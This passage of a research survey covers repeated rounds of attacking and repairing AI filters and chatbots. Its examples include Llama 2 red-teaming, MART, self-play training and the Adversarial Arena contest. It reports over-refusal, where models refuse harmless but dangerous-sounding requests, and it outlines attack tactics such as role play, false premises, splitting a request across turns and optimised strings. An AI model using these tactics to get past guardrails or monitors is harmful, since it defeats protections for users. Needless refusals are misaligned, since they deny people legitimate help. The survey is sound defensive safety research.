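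The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the attackers choose. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 phrases is offensive and each possible filter flags a single phrase. A wrong filter flags a harmless phrase and misses the offensive one. If attackers always report the harmless phrase, the builder eliminates one possibility at a time and may need 999 guesses. If they choose between the two errors at random, they reveal the offensive phrase half the time, and the builder needs only a few rounds on average.

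Braverman and colleagues prove a general version of this for "symmetric" attackers, whose choice depends on where the model and the truth disagree but not on which of them gives which answer. The expected number of rounds is at most 2*d* + 1, where *d* is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the worst sequence of examples can force on the best learner. Since *d* is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, 1,024 rules give a *d* of at most 10, and the builder needs at most 21 rounds on average. The learner can always choose its next proposal so that a counterexample has at least an even chance of lowering *d*.

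Attackers who earn points only for missed insults are not symmetric, because they never report false alarms. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Dinan and colleagues' design, though the hate-speech projects that rewarded both kinds of error come closer to meeting the symmetry condition. If attackers report only that an answer is wrong, without supplying the right label, the bound grows by a factor of about *k* log *k*, where *k* is the number of possible labels.

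If the list of rules is infinite, there may be no limit that holds whichever rule is correct. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) recovers a limit roughly proportional to *d* by assuming that the correct rule, like the counterexamples, is chosen at random.

Real models fall between these theories, since they learn most corrections but not all of them. A builder can check how well a model retains corrections by testing every new version on the failures from all earlier rounds. *RvB* (2026) did this in four rounds of automated attack and repair on a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests to an AI system. Newer guardrails did better even on attacks from the earliest round, so there was no sign of forgetting. But four rounds may be too few to reveal it, since in the 800-message example old failures could not return until after 20 models.

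Discarding old failures altogether is riskier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) shows that when attacker and builder each respond to the other's current strategy, they may never settle on fixed strategies, even in a simple setting where a stable and robust solution exists.

### Signs that it is time to stop

A builder can't use any of these theories to calculate how many rounds to run, because nobody knows ε, δ or *d* for a real task. But the theories can help a builder choose what to measure.

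The clearest sign that it is time to stop is that scores on an independent test have stopped rising. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because scores on their validation data were beginning to level off. *CHASE* (2026), which uses programs to attack and repair a language model, shows a similar pattern. On five kinds of attack held back for testing, the average harmfulness score fell from about 0.48 before any repair to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after the first three rounds. Each improvement was roughly half the one before.

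If each round gains half as much as the one before, all future rounds together will add only as much as the last one did. So if the last round wasn't worth its cost, the builder should stop. But a flat score can be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 examples, a measured accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so one disappointing round is weak evidence that gains have ended.

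A second sign that it may be time to stop is that checkers reject a growing share of apparent failures, as happened after the first round of Adversarial NLI. In Shirali and colleagues' theoretical model, most failures are noise once real errors are less than half as common as randomly labelled cases. More rounds would then mostly teach the trained model to imitate arbitrary decisions. Clarifying the labelling rules should come first, as this reduced disputes in the German hate-speech project. If disputes remain common after that, stopping makes more sense.

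The third is the cost per verified failure, which is the cost of writing and checking one message divided by the verified fooling rate. At 50 cents a message, finding a failure of the insult filter costs $1.67 when the rate is 30%, $2.78 when it is 18%, and $10 when it is 5%. A rising cost may mean that the repairs are working. In *RvB*, attackers needed many more attempts per success in later rounds for most tasks. But a rising cost is a reason to stop when the same money would remove more errors if spent on ordinary data or a better model. If a single failure could do serious harm, finding one may still be worth $10.

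The raw success rate is less useful. In *CHASE*, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds, but the average harmfulness score of its attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.22. A builder who looked only at the success rate would have thought the repairs were making matters worse.

Random testing is a check that does not depend on the attackers' skill. Braverman and colleagues point out that if the first error in a random sample appears only after *n* cases, the model's error rate is probably around 1/*n*. If a moderator reads 500 randomly chosen forum messages and finds that the filter made no mistakes, the filter's error rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. These estimates work only for random messages, since attackers look where they expect to find errors.

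Some results are reasons to change how the next round is run. If old failures return, the builder should give them more weight. If the same messages keep fooling every version, the attackers should write more like them. If retraining is the main expense, fewer and larger rounds may be better. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews theory on models that influence the data they later learn from, including dynamic benchmarks. Collecting more data before each release reduces the number of releases needed but increases the total amount of data. Larger batches work best when the data change a lot in response to each new model, as they do with attackers, although the proofs require the data to change more smoothly than they may in that case.

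A team that stops as soon as the score looks good will tend to overestimate its final model, so it should keep one test set unused until it has decided to stop. In a recent example, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs, each with 12 updates to the defending model. The researchers decided to end training after seeing interim results and considering their budget, and only then drew the final attacks for their diversity checks. The attackers' success rates over all of training were 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% in the three runs. With that much variation, a team that watches only one run could easily stop too early or too late.

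## Running the cycle on chatbots, with human and automated attackers

Most of the models attacked so far chose a label or picked an answer from a passage. A chatbot writes its own reply, which makes every part of a round harder to run.

A person or program has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and these judges can disagree badly. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, tried a published automated attack on a model with strong defences. A rule-based judge counted every attack as a success, but a language model judge found that the defences had stopped most of them.

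Repair is also harder, because a builder can correct a filter by supplying the right label, but a chatbot needs a better reply to learn from. The simplest such reply is a refusal, and a chatbot that learns to refuse too readily becomes useless. Liu and colleagues tested one defensive training method that almost eliminated harmful replies from a Llama model. It also reduced the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered in a test set from 92.4% to 0.4%.

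Finally, an attacker can spread an attack over many messages, none of which has to look harmful alone.

### Crowd workers in conversation with ten bots

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* introduced Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of 5,784 conversations, most of them 14 messages long, in which crowd workers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed what share of people would object. Three other people then checked the labels. About 40% of all the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

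Many workers began by swearing at the bot, but the researchers learned little from this because existing filters already caught profanity. The researchers wrote new instructions that suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead. The bots then gave more unsafe replies, although the workers' own messages became less offensive.

Attacks worked better later in a conversation, so single-message attacks would have missed much of the problem. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message, or roughly fivefold between the bot's first reply and its last. The researchers think workers were discovering the weaknesses of the particular bot they were talking to. The bots may also have been following the tone of the conversation, since they replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of inoffensive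 ones.

Workers also improved from one session to the next, and those who did well in their first session were more likely to come back. This makes collection more efficient, but over several rounds it would distort the success rate.

To repair the chatbot, the researchers trained a filter on these conversations and older data, including the attacks from Dinan and colleagues' project. When the filter flags a message, the chatbot changes the subject to a random harmless topic. On held-out adversarial conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 55.0% without a filter to 94.4% with it. A similar filter trained without the new conversations reached 87.2%, so the new conversations account for about seven points of the gain. People found the chatbot about as engaging as before.

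All of this was one round. The researchers spread the attacks over ten bots, including some that already had filters and one that they had deliberately made hostile. They do not describe attacking the chatbot again after adding its new filter.

### Successive rounds before the release of Llama 2

Meta repeated the cycle before it released its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023. More than 350 people took part in the attacks, according to the company's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023). They produced 14 batches of prompts over several months (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, *MART*, 2023).

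To write a prompt, annotators combined a subject, such as theft or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play or a false premise. At first they also wrote safe replies for the model to imitate. But the model soon wrote more detailed safe replies than most annotators did, so after a few thousand examples they switched to comparing several of its replies and choosing the safest. Their choices were used to train a reward model, a program that scores replies, and the chatbot was then trained to earn high scores. This method doesn't require annotators to write better replies than the model does, but at least one of the model's own replies must be good enough to prefer.

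Meta measured progress by the number of successful prompts per attacker per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter version, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta also reran old attacks and found that, on average, each new model rejected 90% of the prompts that had succeeded against its predecessor.

Meta does not report a rate for an unrepaired model attacked at the same time, so some of the fall may be due to changes in the attackers or their instructions.

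Needless refusals were the main side effect. Meta trained six versions of the chatbot on the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful behaviour and on different shares of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data improved safety scores and left the average helpfulness score unchanged, but it also made the chatbot refuse more legitimate requests. Even with all the safety data, the chatbot wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had chosen because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of toffee. A test of general helpfulness can easily miss these refusals because so few of its prompts sound dangerous.

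A more recent experiment does test both versions at the same time. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for training models to obey higher-priority instructions when someone tries to persuade them not to. In its human test, 127 remote workers attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, a retrained version, and the retrained version with a monitor that checks its output. Each worker received ten combinations of a system and a task type. Those who succeeded at a combination split the bounty for it, usually $510.

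| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Retrained version | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Retrained version with monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The attackers succeeded on only a third as many tasks against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts, so a lack of effort can't explain the fall. They failed in 99.6% of those attempts but still succeeded on more than one task in nine. The result covers a single repair and the kinds of task that the training data were designed for.

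### Retraining the attacker as well as the target

Months of work by hundreds of people are beyond most builders. Ge and colleagues, also at Meta, replaced the human attackers with a language model and retrained it in every round, so that it could keep up with the target. They started both models from the same 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, with some general training in following instructions, and gave the attacker about 1,700 prompts that people had written. Each round then ran as follows:

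1. The attacker received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The target answered the new prompts.
3. One reward model scored each answer for safety and another scored it for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, which learned to turn last round's successes into this round's.
5. Answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness became training data for the target.

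In step 5, unlike in the repair of a filter, the target learned mostly from attacks it had already resisted, because its failures came with no good answer to imitate. In the first round there were too few good answers, so Ge and colleagues generated more by adding a safety instruction before the prompts. In the last round they sampled several answers to each prompt.

The table gives the share of prompts that led to an answer the safety reward model scored as unsafe. The outside test is a set of adversarial prompts from Anthropic.

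| Prompts | Before repair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's own test | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Outside test | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The first round provided about 60% of the total gain on both tests. The fourth added about one point on the project's own prompts and 0.4 points on the outside ones. The attacker's success rate rose in round 2 even though the target had improved on both tests, presumably because the attacker had improved too.

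Ge and colleagues stopped at this point because the attacker now succeeded only about one time in ten, which left too little training data for another round. They thought further progress would need human attackers or other attack methods.

People who checked the answers found a smaller improvement than the reward model measured. On the project's own test, they flagged 17.2% of answers before the repairs and 8.0% after them, a fall of about half, whereas the reward model's figures fell by 85%. The reward model also rated ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had no part in this training, as safer than people did. The gap may therefore arise because the reward model exaggerates the difference between safe and unsafe models, rather than because the target learned to exploit it. People rated only the first and last versions, so we don't know how much improvement they would have found in each round.

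The experiment also compared attackers. A model given examples of successful prompts, but never retrained on them, had the lowest success rate and improved the target least. Another method attached an optimised string of odd characters to each request. It drew more harmful answers than any other attacker in the first round, but became much less effective after one repair because the strings were easy to recognise. A builder planning a single round would have chosen this method, although it was a poor source of training data for repeated repair.

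### What later automated cycles found

Wang and colleagues started with a stronger attacker and a stronger target. The attacker was a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which they gave attack strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers. The target already had one of the best defences available. The attacker worked through 4,000 harmful requests, analysed its failed attempts, and was retrained on its successes. The researchers then repaired the target by training it to refuse the prompts that had worked. They ran this cycle twice, starting each repair from the original target instead of the latest version to limit forgetting.

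They tested every stage on 100 new requests, with eight attempts at each, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. The attacker succeeded on 55% of requests at the start and on 73% after its own training. The first repair cut that to 4%. After more training the attacker reached 9%, and the second repair brought it down to 7%. The last drop is only two requests, so it could easily be chance.

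The second round added little by this measure, but it appears to have helped against the automated attack described at the start of this section, which Wang and colleagues had kept out of the training. By the rule-based judge, that attack's success rate was 100% before any repair, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. After one round, then, the target had nearly stopped the attacker it trained with but was still vulnerable to a different one. By the other judge, however, most of these attacks had failed even before any repair, and the drop after the second round may partly reflect a change in how the target words its answers.

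The attacks changed as the target did. Fictional scenarios and role play were the most common successful strategy in the first round, at about a quarter of the total. Their share was under 5% against the repaired target, where neutral technical language and indirect questions replaced them. The attacker also began to split a request into a series of innocent-looking questions, much like known multi-turn attacks that were not in its ten papers.

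Liu and colleagues replaced separate rounds with self-play, in which a single model alternates between attacker and defender and training updates it continually. The defender earns reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns reward when the defender fails at either, so it can win by disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. The hate-speech projects had adopted much the same rule to prevent false alarms.

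Liu and colleagues also prove that if the attacker and defender in this game reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, every answer is safe, at least according to the reward model. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by using it and the defender would then gain by refusing it, so the two would not be at equilibrium. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

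In practice, the protection carried over to unfamiliar methods of attack, but only in part. These are the success rates of three automated attacks on two sizes of Qwen2.5, before and after self-play:

| Attack | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned conversation over several turns | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
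| Automated optimisation of one prompt | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Self-play helped least against attacks over several turns, which is unsurprising because each training game consisted of one prompt and one answer. The trained target still gave way in two-thirds of planned conversations, so it was hardly secure. The table compares each model only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show whether training against an adaptive attacker works better than training against a fixed one. Ge and colleagues had suggested extending their own cycle to conversations. *MTSA* (2025) does so with automated attacks over several turns, and includes *MART* in its comparisons.

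### What the repairs did to ordinary answers

Wang and colleagues' target model averaged 56.2% on 11 tests of general ability before the two repairs and 56.3% after them, but it did worse on several of them. Its score in school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 60.1% to 54.1%. It lost about seven points on one coding test and gained 14 on another. Most of these losses came with the first repair. The researchers don't report needless refusals separately, and they had included XSTest, a well-known test for such refusals, in the training data.

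In *MART*, helpfulness was 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first on the project's own prompts, but it barely changed on an outside test. Ge and colleagues added no further ordinary examples as the rounds progressed, and used the helpfulness score to screen out bare refusals.

The self-play experiment shows more clearly that ordinary examples can restore a model's general performance while making it easier to attack. In a general test of following instructions, judges preferred the original 14-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-4o's 36.9% of the time, after a correction for length. Self-play alone cut this to 21.0%. When Liu and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversational training, the rate recovered to 38.1%, but the model gave harmful answers to 37.2% of one set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 27.2% after self-play alone. Training against a fixed list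 of attacks lowered the preference rate almost as much as self-play did, to 22.5%, so the loss seems to come from safety training in general rather than from the adaptive attacker.

The effect also depends on the model, so builders can't assume that a training method tested on one model will affect another's helpfulness in the same way. Llama 3.1 answered 98.4% of one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before self-play and 93.6% afterwards. When Liu and colleagues removed the model's private reasoning step before it replies, the figure dropped to 52.8%. The same change made little difference for Qwen.

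The attacker needs monitoring as well. The one that Liu and colleagues trained against an unchanging target relied on a single tactic and drifted away from the requests it was meant to disguise, so some of its apparent successes were answers to a different question. Self-play also takes 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

### Making one round of human attacks go further

Automated attackers can also make a single round of human attacks more useful. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether a program that imitates the first round of attacks could prepare a model for later, unseen rounds. They used classifiers rather than chatbots because Adversarial NLI and the English hate-speech project already had several rounds of human attacks to test on.

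For Adversarial NLI, they trained a generator on about 16,900 training examples from round 1. They chose a T5 model as the generator because it was no better at the task than the BERT model they wanted to protect. They tried two methods. In direct imitation, the generator receives a passage and a label and writes a hypothesis to match. The guided method adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label, and its output largely recombines phrases from real attacks.

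| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and round 1 attacks | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| The same and direct imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| The same and guided imitations | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| The same and automatic word swaps | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |

Trained only on the real attacks from round 1, BERT did no better than chance on the later rounds. Adding the imitations raised its accuracy by 7 to 11 points. The best results on the two unseen rounds, 43.4% and 40.2%, came from different methods. Word swaps, a standard kind of automated attack, mostly lowered accuracy.

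These gains are large compared with what training on real attacks achieved. In Nie and colleagues' tests, BERT scored 33.4 on round 3 after training on the human attacks from both earlier rounds. The comparison is rough because the two projects trained their models differently. Although the imitations contained no information about how attackers would respond to a repaired model, training on them still helped on later rounds. Fuller use of the first round may therefore provide some of the benefit usually credited to another round.

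It isn't clear why the imitations work. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found that only 39% of the direct imitations had the right label, compared with 78% of the guided ones. With three possible labels, 39% is close to chance, yet the direct imitations helped almost as much as the guided ones. The share of attacks that fooled existing models doesn't explain the results either, because word swaps fooled them most often and were the worst training data.

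The hate-speech results are weaker. Sinha and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hateful entry above a random harmless one. Guided imitations of the round 2 attacks raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round 4, but these gains are about the size of the variation between training runs. Direct imitations did not improve AUC on either round.

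The method needs a fair number of human attacks to start from. In a test of direct imitation, a generator trained on about 1,000 human attacks still helped somewhat on both later rounds. With 500, accuracy on round 2 was lower than BERT's accuracy without any imitations. The extra training also lowered accuracy on the ordinary NLI datasets. Nobody attacked the improved models, so it is unknown whether people would have found them harder to fool or would simply have changed tactics.

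### A contest with four tournaments

The 2017 workshop let breakers attack each system once. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by Amazon in which both sides could improve their systems between rounds. Five university teams built automated attackers and five defended a coding assistant. The attackers tried to make the assistant write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. The contest had four official tournaments and 13 practice runs.

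In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations of up to five exchanges with every defender, for a total of 5,000 conversations. The organisers discarded conversations cut short by technical failures, which left 19,683 across the four tournaments.

All the defenders began with the same 8-billion-parameter model. Between tournaments they could retrain it, change its standing instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, and have it review its own drafts. The extra components could total no more than 800 million parameters, so that nobody could use a large model to protect a weak one. Each reply had to arrive within 45 seconds. Attackers could combine any open models with planning software, but neither side could use closed commercial models during play.

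The tournaments demanded far more of the teams than the workshop, where builders only had to upload an unchanged system's answers. For each tournament, a team had to keep a live system running through 1,000 conversations, study the labelled results, work out what its opponents were doing and improve its system before the next tournament. Several teams built their own practice opponents because the official tournaments were too infrequent to test every idea.

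The scoring discouraged easy wins. An attacker's success rate was multiplied by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. For defenders, the formula was

score = average share of attacks stopped × (utility / 100)^4

where utility measures performance on harmless tasks, capped at the original model's level. A team that stopped 95% of attacks but let its utility slip to 90 would score 62. One that stopped 80% with no loss of utility would score 80.

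Judging remained difficult. A program first scanned any Python code for security flaws, and one flaw was enough for the attacker to win, although such programs raise false alarms. If no flaw was found, three security experts voted. In the organisers' analysis of agreement, the experts were unanimous in 73% of conversations, but in only 38% of those where the majority sided with the attacker, so many of the recorded successes rested on a split vote.

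To test whether the data were useful, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on the conversations in which the defender had behaved safely. On one benchmark, the share of its code that was secure rose from 72.6% to 86.0%. On another, the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that it refused rose from 57.1% to 73.9%. The paper's headline gains of 18.47% and 29.42% are relative to the starting scores. Neither benchmark counts refusals of harmless requests. Because the training pooled data from all four tournaments, the results can't show whether the later ones produced better material than the first.

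The researchers offer some evidence that the later tournaments added variety. They measured the distance in meaning between conversations, with higher numbers meaning less alike. The average distance was 0.302 within a tournament and 0.327 between tournaments. The gap was slightly wider for attacking teams, at 0.290 within a team's data and 0.321 between teams. By this crude measure, bringing in another attacking team changed the data at least as much as holding another tournament did.

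Repetition also created a strategic problem that a single round doesn't have. Attackers who did well in one tournament revealed their best methods, and defenders had blocked many of them by the next, which probably helps explain why the attackers' rankings changed so much. If only the final tournament had counted, teams would have had a reason to save their strongest attacks for it, and the earlier data would have lacked them. Goyal and colleagues suggest counting every tournament towards the result. They also suggest rewarding attackers for covering all the kinds of harm, because in the later stages most had concentrated on insecure code, which was the easiest to obtain.
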